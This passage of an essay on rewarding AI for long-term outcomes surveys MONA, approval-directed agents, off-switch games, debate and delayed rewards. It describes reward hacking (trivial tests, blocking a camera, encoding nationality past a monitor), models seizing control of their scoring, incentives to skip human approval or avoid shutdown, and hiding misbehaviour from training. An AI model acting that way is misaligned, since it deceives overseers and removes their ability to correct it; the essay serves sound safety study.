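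Short episodes don't remove the problem if the developer still wants long-term results. Suppose an evaluator rewards a business agent today for decisions that look likely to make the company successful in three years. The evaluator may be unable to tell whether those decisions will also do great harm to other people, so training could give the agent the goal of making the company successful regardless of that harm. An evaluator who waited three years before giving the reward could check whether the decisions had caused such harm.

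A system could also be dangerous without any goal beyond the episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers models that learn to seek reward, and argues that the danger depends largely on how long such a model takes its episode to be. A model rewarded after one small task has almost no time to take control of anything, but for a model that treats its whole deployment as one episode, taking control of the scoring may be the best way to get a high score. A tutor rewarded after ten years would have that long to take control of its scoring.

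Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, propose a ban on sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods. They argue that this kind of planning gives agents an incentive to deceive people and resist control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this when the agents are capable enough.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman doubt that long-term planning would give AI much of an advantage. The real world is chaotic, so beyond some point even a clever planner predicts no better than a simple rule of thumb. They expect AI to be most useful for work that people can judge on its merits, such as a program or a bridge design. They would rather have an AI adviser that explains each decision than an AI chief executive whose strategy the board has to follow blindly. As partial support, they cite Swedish army tests in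 which the heads of large companies scored lower than doctors (6.7 against 7.4) although they earned three times as much.

Those scores are weak evidence about a system far more capable than any doctor. Barak and Edelman also wrote when GPT-3 was prominent and reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly in games, which is no longer true. But if long-range planning does bring diminishing returns, a developer gives up less by leaving it to people.

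There is little direct evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks failed in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused internal access, added monitoring that covers whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It attributes part of the risk to persistence, which gives a model more opportunities to do something unwanted. This is a reason to monitor long tasks closely, but it doesn't show that the model had acquired long-term goals.

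Carlsmith also describes how an AI system could help someone reach a distant goal without having that goal itself. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. The system proposes the next step, and its only aim is a good rating for that step. If the person can recognise good steps, even ones they couldn't think of themselves, the system's best strategy is to propose steps that lead to the billion. If the person is a poor judge, the likely result is a plan that looks good but fails, rather than a plan to seize power.

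### Approving actions instead of rewarding results

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent doesn't need a goal of its own, because any planning for the future comes from the overseer's judgement of the actions.

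Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA train the system to choose the action a, in situation s, that maximises

ordinary: r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA: r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Later rewards don't affect the current action, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0.

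Suppose the research proposer can spend a week either on a pilot study or on redesigning the database that will later be used to measure its projects' success. Neither brings any reward that week. The pilot leads to a later reward of 6, and the redesign leads to 10 because the new database counts more projects as successes. Ordinary training therefore favours the redesign. Under MONA, a reviewer might give the pilot an approval of 7 and the redesign 3 because the redesign seems an odd use of a week. Training then favours the pilot, even though the reviewer didn't notice that the redesign would inflate the later reward.

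Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three small settings where cheating takes at least two steps. The first two used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and both training methods received the same scores.

| Task | Possible cheat | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write correct but trivial tests that any program can pass | High measured score, poor results on hidden tests | Lower measured score, better results on hidden tests |
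| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide | Hide the nationality in the wording | Decisions depended on nationality | Decisions did not depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera and score twice | Cheated in 91.5% of cases | Never cheated |

In the loan task, nationality predicted the "correct" decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time, so the model could score higher by using nationality and hiding that it had. One applicant was a teacher whose income exceeded her expenses by $355 a year. The model's summary described her finances calmly when she was Welsh but emphasized the thin margin when she was English. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality flagged neither summary.

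In the camera task, the overseer's foresight didn't need to be perfect. Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's approval and let the agent look a few steps ahead to compensate. Even with large errors, some length of lookahead produced good behaviour. The agent failed the task if it looked too few steps ahead, and learned to block the camera if it looked too many.

### How approval can fail

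MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. A chatbot that flatters its user is rewarded at once, and so is a model that oversells the prospects of its research proposal. In the programming task, the model sometimes listed the expected answers in its code instead of solving the problem, and the researchers added a penalty for long programs to discourage this. If the research proposer writes one document and a reviewer scores it, the whole task is a single step, so MONA adds nothing to an ordinary rating.

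In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, discussed Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that an overseer who approves an action has to predict where it will lead and may be wrong. For example, an overseer may approve the first paragraph of an AI-written book because the book seems likely to sell well, without realizing that it would sell because it is propaganda. Lindner accepts that a system could earn high approval this way, but he thinks training is unlikely to produce such strategies because their early steps usually look strange or pointless.

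Filan concluded that approval is least safe when the overseer correctly predicts a high payoff but not the trick the system will use to get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the payoff won't reward the trick, and one who understands the trick will reject it. Lindner considers such partial foresight uncommon among people but agrees that a prediction market could produce it, since traders bet on the result and needn't care how it comes about.

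Filan also questioned whether the programming result came from MONA itself. If the first step had earned points only for correct tests, trivial tests would have scored as well as thorough ones. Lindner answered that the language model doing the scoring probably gave thorough tests higher scores without being told to, and that the team had not tried scoring correctness alone. Part of the result may therefore depend on the scoring model's preference for thorough tests.

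Whether approval prevents cheating depends heavily on how the overseer forms it. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each loan application and used the result as the approval for the summary. The system learned to signal nationality to the copy and resumed cheating. They rank the alternatives by how much the approval depends on results. An overseer's own estimate of an action's usefulness is among the safest, a prediction market is riskier, a simulated outcome is riskier still, and approval based on the real outcome amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

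That ranking conflicts with RLHS. RLHS uses simulated outcomes to protect raters from a chatbot's false claims, while MONA protects against plans that corrupt later scores. Over ten years, an AI tutor could both mislead its raters and corrupt its later scores, so its developer would have to decide which risk matters more. Farquhar and colleagues would keep outcomes out of the approval and use other methods to catch false claims.

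Few people have tried to replicate the work. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the 91.5% and 0% figures using the MONA team's released data, not a full new training run. Heath also replaced the perfect approval with models that had to learn what to approve. With the best of these, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It trained for only 1,536 steps, while the original used about a million, so it had probably not learned much yet. It is still unclear whether a well-trained but imperfect overseer would prevent cheating.

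### The cost of relying on what overseers can foresee

Move 37 of the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 looked like a mistake to expert commentators, but it helped AlphaGo win. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would have made that move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have foreseen its value. In Go this would have been a pure loss, since the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward is imperfect, an incomprehensible action that scores well may be brilliant or may exploit an error in the scoring, so MONA gives up brilliant actions of this kind to avoid those that exploit errors.

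The loss may be smaller than the example suggests. Filan noted that Lee Sedol didn't laugh at the move but thought about it for a long time, and that experts can often see the point of an unexpected Go move once someone plays out the next ten. Filan suggested training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur to see how far it would surpass the amateur, an informative experiment that would need few resources. Lindner compared this to supervising students, whose research proposals often contain great ideas that he recognises but wouldn't have had himself.

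This is plausible for ideas whose merit experts can recognise by reading the proposal. It is less plausible for papers that their field ignored for decades, because many experts read those and saw no merit in them. An approval reward would make a proposer better at finding research that today's experts can appreciate, and would give it no reason to propose any other kind. A funder could set aside part of its budget for proposals that reviewers don't understand, but it would have to choose them by a method other than expert review, such as a lottery.

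Developers can usually detect and correct cheating by current systems, so Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for them. They see it as preparation for systems that people can no longer check.

### Keeping the system unsure of the goal

In an assistance game, the system treats human judgements as evidence about a goal it hasn't been given. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The person and the system share one reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, so the system has to learn this by watching, asking and accepting corrections.

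The same researchers' *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) examines when such a machine lets a person switch it off. The machine can act, do nothing or propose the action and let the person decide. If U is the action's worth to the person, and the person always decides correctly, the gain from asking is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

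Suppose the spending adviser considers a new clinic programme that is worth +10 with a probability of 0.6 and −12 with a probability of 0.4. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 on average. If a perfect judge decides, the bad version never happens, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A judge who is right with probability q approves the good version with probability q and the bad one with probability 1 − q, so asking is worth

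6q − 4.8(1 − q) = 10.8q − 4.8

| How often the judge is right | Value of asking | Value of acting without asking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.00 | 1.20 |
| 70% | 2.76 | 1.20 |
| 56% | about 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 1.20 |

If a human judge is right less than about 56% of the time, the AI adviser does better by acting without asking. Judges come closest to that threshold when outcomes are years away. Bao and colleagues found that two reviewers agree on which of two papers is better 61% of the time. If reviewers err independently and equally often, each is right about 73% of the time, which would be above the threshold. But those reviewers were judging finished papers, and people may be less accurate when judging what a programme will have done by 2036.

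The incentive to ask also shrinks as the system becomes more confident. If the adviser puts the chance of success at 95%, acting without asking is worth 8.9, and asking is better only if the judge is right more than 94% of the time. The adviser makes this comparison using its own estimates of the programme and the judge, so it may skip asking when its confidence is unjustified. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) shows that errors in the designers' assumptions about people can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command.

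In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues prove that when a machine and a person see different things, the machine may avoid the off-switch because it knows something the person doesn't. This can happen even if the person is perfectly rational and the machine fully shares their interests. An AI adviser with ten years of health records would often know things that its user doesn't.

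Laidlaw and colleagues made assistance games work on a larger scale in *AssistanceZero* (2025). They trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses they had in mind. People needed significantly fewer actions with its help. But they could see within seconds whether the assistant had misplaced a block, and their plans for the house didn't depend on the assistant. A pupil can't correct a tutor that quickly, and the tutor partly shapes what the pupil wants.

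### Debate, critique and decomposition

Approval and the off-switch both depend on how well the human judges, so a third group of researchers tries to use AI to improve that judgement. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person picks the winner, which earns the reward. The researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. In an early test, a program acting as the judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 89% of the time when two debaters chose them.

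Khan and colleagues tested debate with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could read a story and quote from it, while the judges answered questions about the story without reading it. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help, and weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

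Results from 2025 are more mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, two opposing AI advisers improved people's accuracy in judging factual claims, on topics such as COVID-19, by roughly 4 to 10% compared with one adviser. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, by Engels and colleagues, measured how often a weaker model could oversee one strong enough to beat it in about ten out of eleven contests. Oversight succeeded 52% of the time in debate and less than 14% of the time in three other games.

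All these questions had known answers, which the researchers needed in order to score the judges. The answer to a forecast for 2036 isn't known yet, and debaters have no source to quote that shows it. They could still remind a judge of a forgotten risk or expose a false claim about past programmes. A developer could test how much this helps by holding debates on old forecasting questions, if the debaters didn't already know the answers.

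Long chains of reasoning are a particular weakness of debate. Suppose a proposal will produce a treatment only if 20 separate assumptions hold. If each is 98% likely, the chance that all of them hold is 67%, but if each is 95% likely, it is only 36%. A judge can hardly tell 98% from 95%, and the opposing debater may not be able to point to one wrong step. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras address this problem by having one system divide a claim into parts and the other estimate how likely each part is. They prove that honest answers can win, but only for arguments whose conclusion doesn't change when the estimates shift slightly, which excludes the example of the 20 assumptions.

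A model can help human reviewers by criticising the work they have to judge. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes a model trained to criticise computer code. For naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its criticism to that of human experts 63% of the time, although it also invented some problems. Another method, decomposition, divides a task into pieces small enough to check. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), another OpenAI team had a model summarise short passages and then summarise the summaries, so that no rater needed to read a whole book. About 5% of the results were as good as human summaries. A reviewer could likewise check a research plan's budget, statistics and method separately, but would still have to consider the plan as a whole to judge whether the project is worth ten years.

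On research taste, Bao and colleagues found that language models' ratings correlated weakly with scientists' ratings, which is discouraging. A scientist who relied on such a model to spot weak ideas would often get a different opinion without knowing whether it was better.

### Treating the reward as provisional

Even if no judge can see ten years ahead, a developer can plan to find out later where the judges went wrong. The medical charity could record its forecast for the tuberculosis project separately from its value judgement, for example "a 40% chance of a cheaper test by 2031" and "worth 40,000 healthy years if it works", instead of rating the project 7 out of 10. In 2031 it can check the forecast against what happened and ask people again how much the test is worth. Any correction could go into the reward model that scores later proposals.

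Such records take almost no effort to keep, and they matter because experts tend to overrate their own foresight. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts over roughly two decades for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts did worse than simple statistical rules, and many remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they had been.

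Comparison groups cost more, but they can reveal benefits as well as harm. In the 1960s, researchers in Ypsilanti, Michigan, assigned 58 poor children to the Perry Preschool and 65 to a group without preschool. The preschool children's IQ advantage faded within a few years, so an evaluator relying on IQ scores would have called the programme a failure. But at 40, 60% of the preschool group earned more than $20,000 a year, compared with 40% of the others, and 36% had been arrested five or more times, compared with 55%. The groups were small and the assignment wasn't perfectly random, so the exact figures are uncertain. An AI tutoring company could follow a comparison group in the same way, though platforms' experience suggests that few companies would keep it going for more than a year or two.

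A scheduled review requires someone to justify the reward again. Texas has reviewed its state agencies this way since 1977. Each agency closes on a set date, usually after 12 years, unless the legislature renews it. Legislators have renewed most agencies, often with changes, and abolished or merged dozens. An AI company could likewise give each rubric an expiry date, so that an old compromise between exam results and independence wouldn't continue just because nobody had reviewed it.

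Retroactive funding pays for results after they are known. Its supporters argue that people can agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be useful. Optimism, a cryptocurrency project, has tried this for free software and educational material. It gave $1 million to 58 projects in its first round and 30 million of its tokens to 501 projects in its third, which ended in early 2024. Few voters can examine 501 projects, and later that year Optimism had voters choose among measurements of impact instead of judging each project. Voters were therefore relying on proxies again, even though they were judging past results, and most of the projects were only a few years old.

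Governments have tied payment to later results through social impact bonds, where investors pay for a programme and get their money back only if it works. In Peterborough, England, a bond paid for support for men who had served short prison sentences. Reconvictions fell by 9% against a comparison group, above the target of 7.5%, and the investors were repaid in 2017 with about 3% interest a year. A similar programme for young people in New York's Rikers Island jail did not reduce reoffending, and it ended early at the investors' expense. Both contracts worked as intended, but they depended on a result that officials could count within about a year or two of release.

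A school system could hold back half of a tutoring company's fee until the pupils are 17. This would give the company, which sets the AI tutor's reward, a stake in the late outcome without giving the tutor itself a distant goal. Small companies can't wait ten years for their money, so investors would have to advance it, and they would choose which companies to fund by forecasting whose pupils will do well. The company might then also reward its tutor for whatever impresses the investors.

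### When approval becomes a formality

Anyone who approves actions all day may stop reading them. According to a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the drug safety alerts on their computers. Some of those alerts were pointless, and people who see many useless warnings learn to dismiss the useful ones too.

Approval rewards require a lot of reviewers' time. If an agent takes 100 steps a day and a reviewer spends two minutes on each, reviewing that one agent takes more than three hours a day. A company with thousands of agents would have to train a model to imitate the reviewer, and would then depend on the kind of learned overseer that Heath tested. The human reviewers could concentrate on a random sample and on the decisions that are hardest to reverse.

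A company can also measure whether its reviewers are paying attention. Airports insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans and count how many the staff notice. A developer could insert flawed research proposals and count how many the reviewers catch. Their approval of other proposals is more meaningful if they catch 18 out of 20 than if they catch four. The test covers only flaws that somebody knows how to plant, so it can't show whether reviewers would notice a project that fails for a reason nobody has thought of.

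### When competitors reward outcomes anyway

Competition may lead companies to abandon even careful human approval. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter agent that learned only from whether it completed its tasks. After training on just 90 tasks, it reached the top of the leaderboard for AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. Rewarding outcomes is cheap and effective when a computer can check them, so a company that paid experts to approve every step could fall behind. Carlsmith thinks people may well train systems with long-term goals even if safer methods would work.

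Companies may also ignore warnings. Redwood Research describes a developer that finds signs of misbehaviour in its model and can release it anyway, train against those signs or fall behind its competitors. Training against the signs may only teach the model to hide its misbehaviour.

When an outcome takes ten years, competitors can't quickly reward the real result. They can only reward exam marks, early citations or quarterly revenue, which customers may mistake for the result. In Farquhar and colleagues' programming task, ordinary training got the higher measured score but did worse on the hidden tests. A company that uses approval as the reward therefore needs to show buyers the equivalent of the hidden tests, such as published results from a comparison group.

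Redwood Research also suggests a way to reduce the loss of usefulness. A developer could use MONA to train a model to pursue the score for each action, then drop the approval scores when deploying it and give every action the same final reward. In theory, the model would be as useful as one trained on outcomes, but would have little room to carry out a plan to take control within a single action. Redwood Research warns that MONA might not produce such a model, and that the model might still coordinate its separate actions.

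If a rule bound every company, none would be at a competitive disadvantage for following it. Cohen and colleagues want to ban building highly capable long-term planning agents and to strictly control the resources needed to build them, because they don't trust tests to identify the dangerous ones. Such a rule would have to distinguish an agent that plans ten years ahead from one that proposes a good next step in someone else's ten-year plan, and the two can look much alike from the outside.
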